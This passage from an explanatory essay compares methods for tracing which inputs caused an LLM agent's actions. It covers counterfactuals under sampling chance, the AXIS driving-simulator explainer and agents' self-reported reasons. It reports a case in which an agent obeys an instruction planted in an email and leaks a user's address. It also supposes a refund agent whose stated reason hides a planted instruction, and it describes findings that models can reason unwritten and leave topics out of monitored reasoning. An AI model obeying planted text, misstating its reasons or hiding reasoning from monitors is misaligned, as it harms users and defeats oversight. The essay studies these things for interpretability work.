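If an email raises the probability of an action from 0.001 to 0.2, its score is log 200, or about 5.3. The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring components by adding two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the log probability of the action when we remove the sentence. "Hold" is the log probability of the action given that sentence alone, minus its log probability given the full history up to that point. Roughly, drop measures whether the sentence was necessary and hold measures whether it was sufficient.

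Qian and colleagues applied this method to eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model. In one, an assistant with access to private email read a message containing a planted instruction and sent the user's address to a stranger. The method gave its highest scores to that message and, within it, to the planted instruction. In another, a financial adviser set up to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user reported earning $800 with an expensive laptop that the adviser had argued against.

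Five people also marked the sentences they thought most likely to have led to each action. In 93.75% of cases, the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. But the annotators did not know what had caused the actions, so a method could score well by finding sentences that people consider good reasons, even if the model had responded to something else.

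The order of the components also affects their scores. If two emails contain the same instruction, the first gets most of the credit, because the action is already likely when the second arrives. And if the agent writes "I will now issue a refund" just before doing so, that thought may score highly although it only passes on an earlier decision.

The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it changes | What it explains | How its developers tested it |
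|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | a step, by drawing it again | any outcome that the developer defines | artificial models with known answers |
| CausalFlow | a step, by correcting it | only why a run failed | counting repaired runs |
| Agentic attribution | how much of the history the model can read | a single action, whatever came of it | comparison with human annotations |

Causal Agent Replay can explain an action if a developer defines the outcome as 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. CausalFlow does not offer this option because it needs a successful outcome as its target.

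### What chance leaves open

Causal Agent Replay and agentic attribution both rely on probabilities, which may not be enough to answer a question about a particular action. Suppose an agent issues a refund with probability 0.6 if the customer complains and 0.5 otherwise. One customer complained and got a refund, and we want to know the probability that the agent would not have issued it without the complaint.

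Imagine that the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, after a complaint, issues a refund if the number is below 0.6. There are several ways to continue the story:

- Without a complaint, the agent uses the same number and issues a refund if it is below 0.5. The complaint then made the difference only if the number was between 0.5 and 0.6. Given that it was below 0.6, the probability of this is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6.
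- Without a complaint, the agent draws a new number. What happened after the complaint is then irrelevant, and the answer is 1/2.
- Without a complaint, the agent uses the same number but issues a refund if it is 0.5 or more. The complaint then made the difference whenever the number was below 0.5, and the answer is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6.

| Random draw | Refund either way | Only with a complaint | Only without one | Never |
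|---|---|---|---|---|
| same number, same direction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| new number | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| same number, opposite direction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

In every row, the agent issues a refund with probability 0.6 after a complaint and 0.5 without one. Other arrangements can give any answer between 1/6 and 5/6, but none outside that range. We could run the agent a million times in each situation and still not know which row is right, because the runs only let us estimate the two probabilities.

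The problem is less serious when a change has a large effect. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the answer would lie between about 0.947 and 1, however the random draws were related. The problem also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how much complaints raise the refund rate, because the increase is 10 percentage points regardless of how the draws are related.

### Should we reuse the random draw?

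Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the answer is 1/2. On this view, we should treat the language model's sampling as real chance and leave the random number out of the causal model. The output from the actual prompt is then no evidence of what a different prompt would have produced. To find out what the language model might have written, we run it on the altered prompt as many times as we need. This works even for a commercial model whose sampling procedure is secret.

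Beckers proves that this follows from his general theory of counterfactuals in models with chance. Under that theory, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs, and otherwise we sample it again. In a language model, every word depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt means sampling every later word again. In a Markov decision process, if a changed run reaches the same state and action as the actual run at the same step, the result of that step is also the same. An agent with tools combines both cases. If a re-run makes the same call to a weather service at the same moment, it should arguably get the same report.

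One objection is that computers don't use true chance. They calculate their random numbers from a seed, so there is a fact about which number the agent used. If it was 0.55 and the agent used it in the first of the three ways above, then without the complaint there would have been no refund. Beckers replies that a seed might come from the time of day. The model could then have written something different just because we also imagine asking on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, which has nothing to do with what we wanted to know about the model.

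Two research groups have instead proposed methods that reuse the random draw through the Gumbel-max trick, which favours counterfactual answers that stay close to the actual one. For a choice between two actions, it works like the first row of the table and gives a probability of 1/6 for the refund. Beckers considers this useful for some purposes, such as comparing language models with fewer runs. But he argues that it is a bad basis for explanations, because someone looking for a small change that would have altered the answer does not want a method biased toward keeping it the same. His example is a model that picks one of 1,000 answers, all equally likely under either prompt. If we require the counterfactual to be stable in this sense, the model would certainly have given the same answer to the other prompt, even though a new run with that prompt has only a 1/1,000 chance of producing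 it.

Reusing the draws has a different advantage when an agent takes many steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows this with an artificial run of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1. Step 2 retrieves some information. Step 4 acts on it, copying step 2 with probability 0.9 and doing the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, while steps 1 and 3 do nothing. In the actual run, steps 2 and 4 both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. Mahale calculates how much the average outcome changes if we redraw one step and then treat the later steps in different ways:

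| Step redrawn | Later steps use new random numbers | Later steps reuse the old ones | Later steps keep their actual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (does nothing) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieves) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 (does nothing) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (acts) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, a step that does nothing appears exactly as important as the retrieval, because redrawing that step also redraws the retrieval, whereas reusing the original numbers gives such steps an importance of exactly zero.

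But a step that gets zero may still have affected the outcome. In about one run in ten, step 4 does the opposite of step 2. If we change step 2 and reuse the old random number, step 4 changes in the other direction and the outcome stays at 1/2, so the retrieval gets zero. We can reveal its effect by holding step 4 at its actual value, as the Halpern–Pearl definition does with the robot's lidar alarm. A step can also get zero because the model always makes the same choice there, so redrawing it changes nothing. Mahale therefore recommends checking how often a redraw produced a different action.

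Mahale also compared this approach with Shah's point-of-commitment rule in 60 runs of the artificial model. Shah's rule picked step 4 every time, while the method that reuses the random numbers ranked step 2 as most important in 52 of the 60. Shah's rule finds the last point at which the outcome was still open, and the other method finds the step whose own action made the most difference. Mahale does not conclude that Shah's rule is wrong. Anyone who reports "the step that caused this" has to specify which they mean.

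Reusing random numbers is harder in a real language model. Each possible next word can be given a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability, and the chosen word is the one whose segment contains the random number. If a change in the prompt makes an early word slightly more likely, the segments after it shift, and the same number may select a different word. Mahale recommends a method that makes the two runs choose the same word as often as their probabilities allow. In one simulation with 32 possible words, it produced the same word 82% of the time, compared with 41% for reusing the number directly. With vocabularies of up to 100,000 words, direct reuse sometimes gave the same word less than 1% of the time.

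Even the probabilities may not be reproducible. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the model's calculations depended slightly on how many other requests the server was handling.

Mahale tested these methods only on artificial data, and they still require us to choose how to treat chance. The figure of 1/6 for the refund results from our choice to make the two runs agree as often as possible. For a claim about one particular refund, it seems safer to report the whole range from 1/6 to 5/6, or to explain which treatment of chance the figure depends on. We can reuse the old random numbers only if someone recorded them. Mahale notes that EU law has given people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk AI decisions since August 2026,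 but that the duty to keep logs for such systems starts only in December 2027.

### A language model that questions a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated cars by letting a language model choose which interventions to try. The language model receives a description of the traffic and a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" It can then use a driving simulator to add a vehicle, remove one, make one do something else at a given time, or look up what one was doing. The simulator runs the changed scene with the cars' own planning software and reports the result in words. After at most ten rounds, the language model writes an explanation.

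In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. When AXIS removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When AXIS makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, the drive becomes slower and less safe. The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 was in its way. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had created space by moving ahead, which gets the cause wrong.

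Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, acted as the judge. It compared each explanation with one by an expert and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and its next action:

| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
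| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. So several explanations written without the simulator made the judge worse at predicting the goal than it was with no explanation.

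Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison gives AXIS an advantage. AXIS writes a new explanation after each round, and the table uses the one the judge rated highest, whereas the models working alone had a single attempt. The standard errors are also large, at about 0.3 for correctness and 10 percentage points for the predictions. No people took part in the evaluation, and Gyevnár and colleagues say a study with human participants should follow.

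AXIS did well on the five scenes with ordinary driving but struggled when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. The language models never queried the simulator about what would happen if someone drove irrationally, apparently because they treated all drivers as sensible. The simulator could have tested this, but an automated investigator, like a human one, can miss a cause by failing to consider it.

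### The agent's own reasons

We can also ask a language-model agent why it acted, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This takes much less work than running experiments, and it may suggest causes that nobody had thought of. But the agent's explanation may sound plausible without describing what actually caused the action.

Interventions can test such an explanation. Beckers suggests asking the model what it would have answered if the prompt had been different, then giving it that prompt and comparing the two answers. He cites a 2025 study by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, which found that language models did rather poorly on tests of this kind. The study assumed that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. With Beckers's account, one can also test models that sample their answers, by checking the prediction against the distribution of answers over many runs.

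Suppose the support agent says it gave a refund because the parcel was late. We can run it again with a parcel that arrived on time. If it gives refunds just as often, the delay probably did not matter. But the delay could still have been one of two sufficient reasons, so we should also remove the hidden instruction, first alone and then together with the delay. If refunds stop when only the instruction is removed, the agent's stated reason was wrong or at least badly incomplete.

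Reasoning that the agent writes before it acts is part of the run, so we can intervene on it too. In the grid experiments of Okcu and colleagues, transplanted reasoning strongly affected the model's moves. This shows that written reasoning can be a cause of an action, but not that it includes all the other causes.

Tests of new models before their release indicate that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

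One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

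If a model can work through a 40-minute problem without writing anything down, it can decide on a refund for reasons that don't appear in its text. Deleting the hidden instruction and running the agent again would still show the instruction's effect. But if the agent's written reasoning never mentions the instruction, an investigator may not think to delete it.
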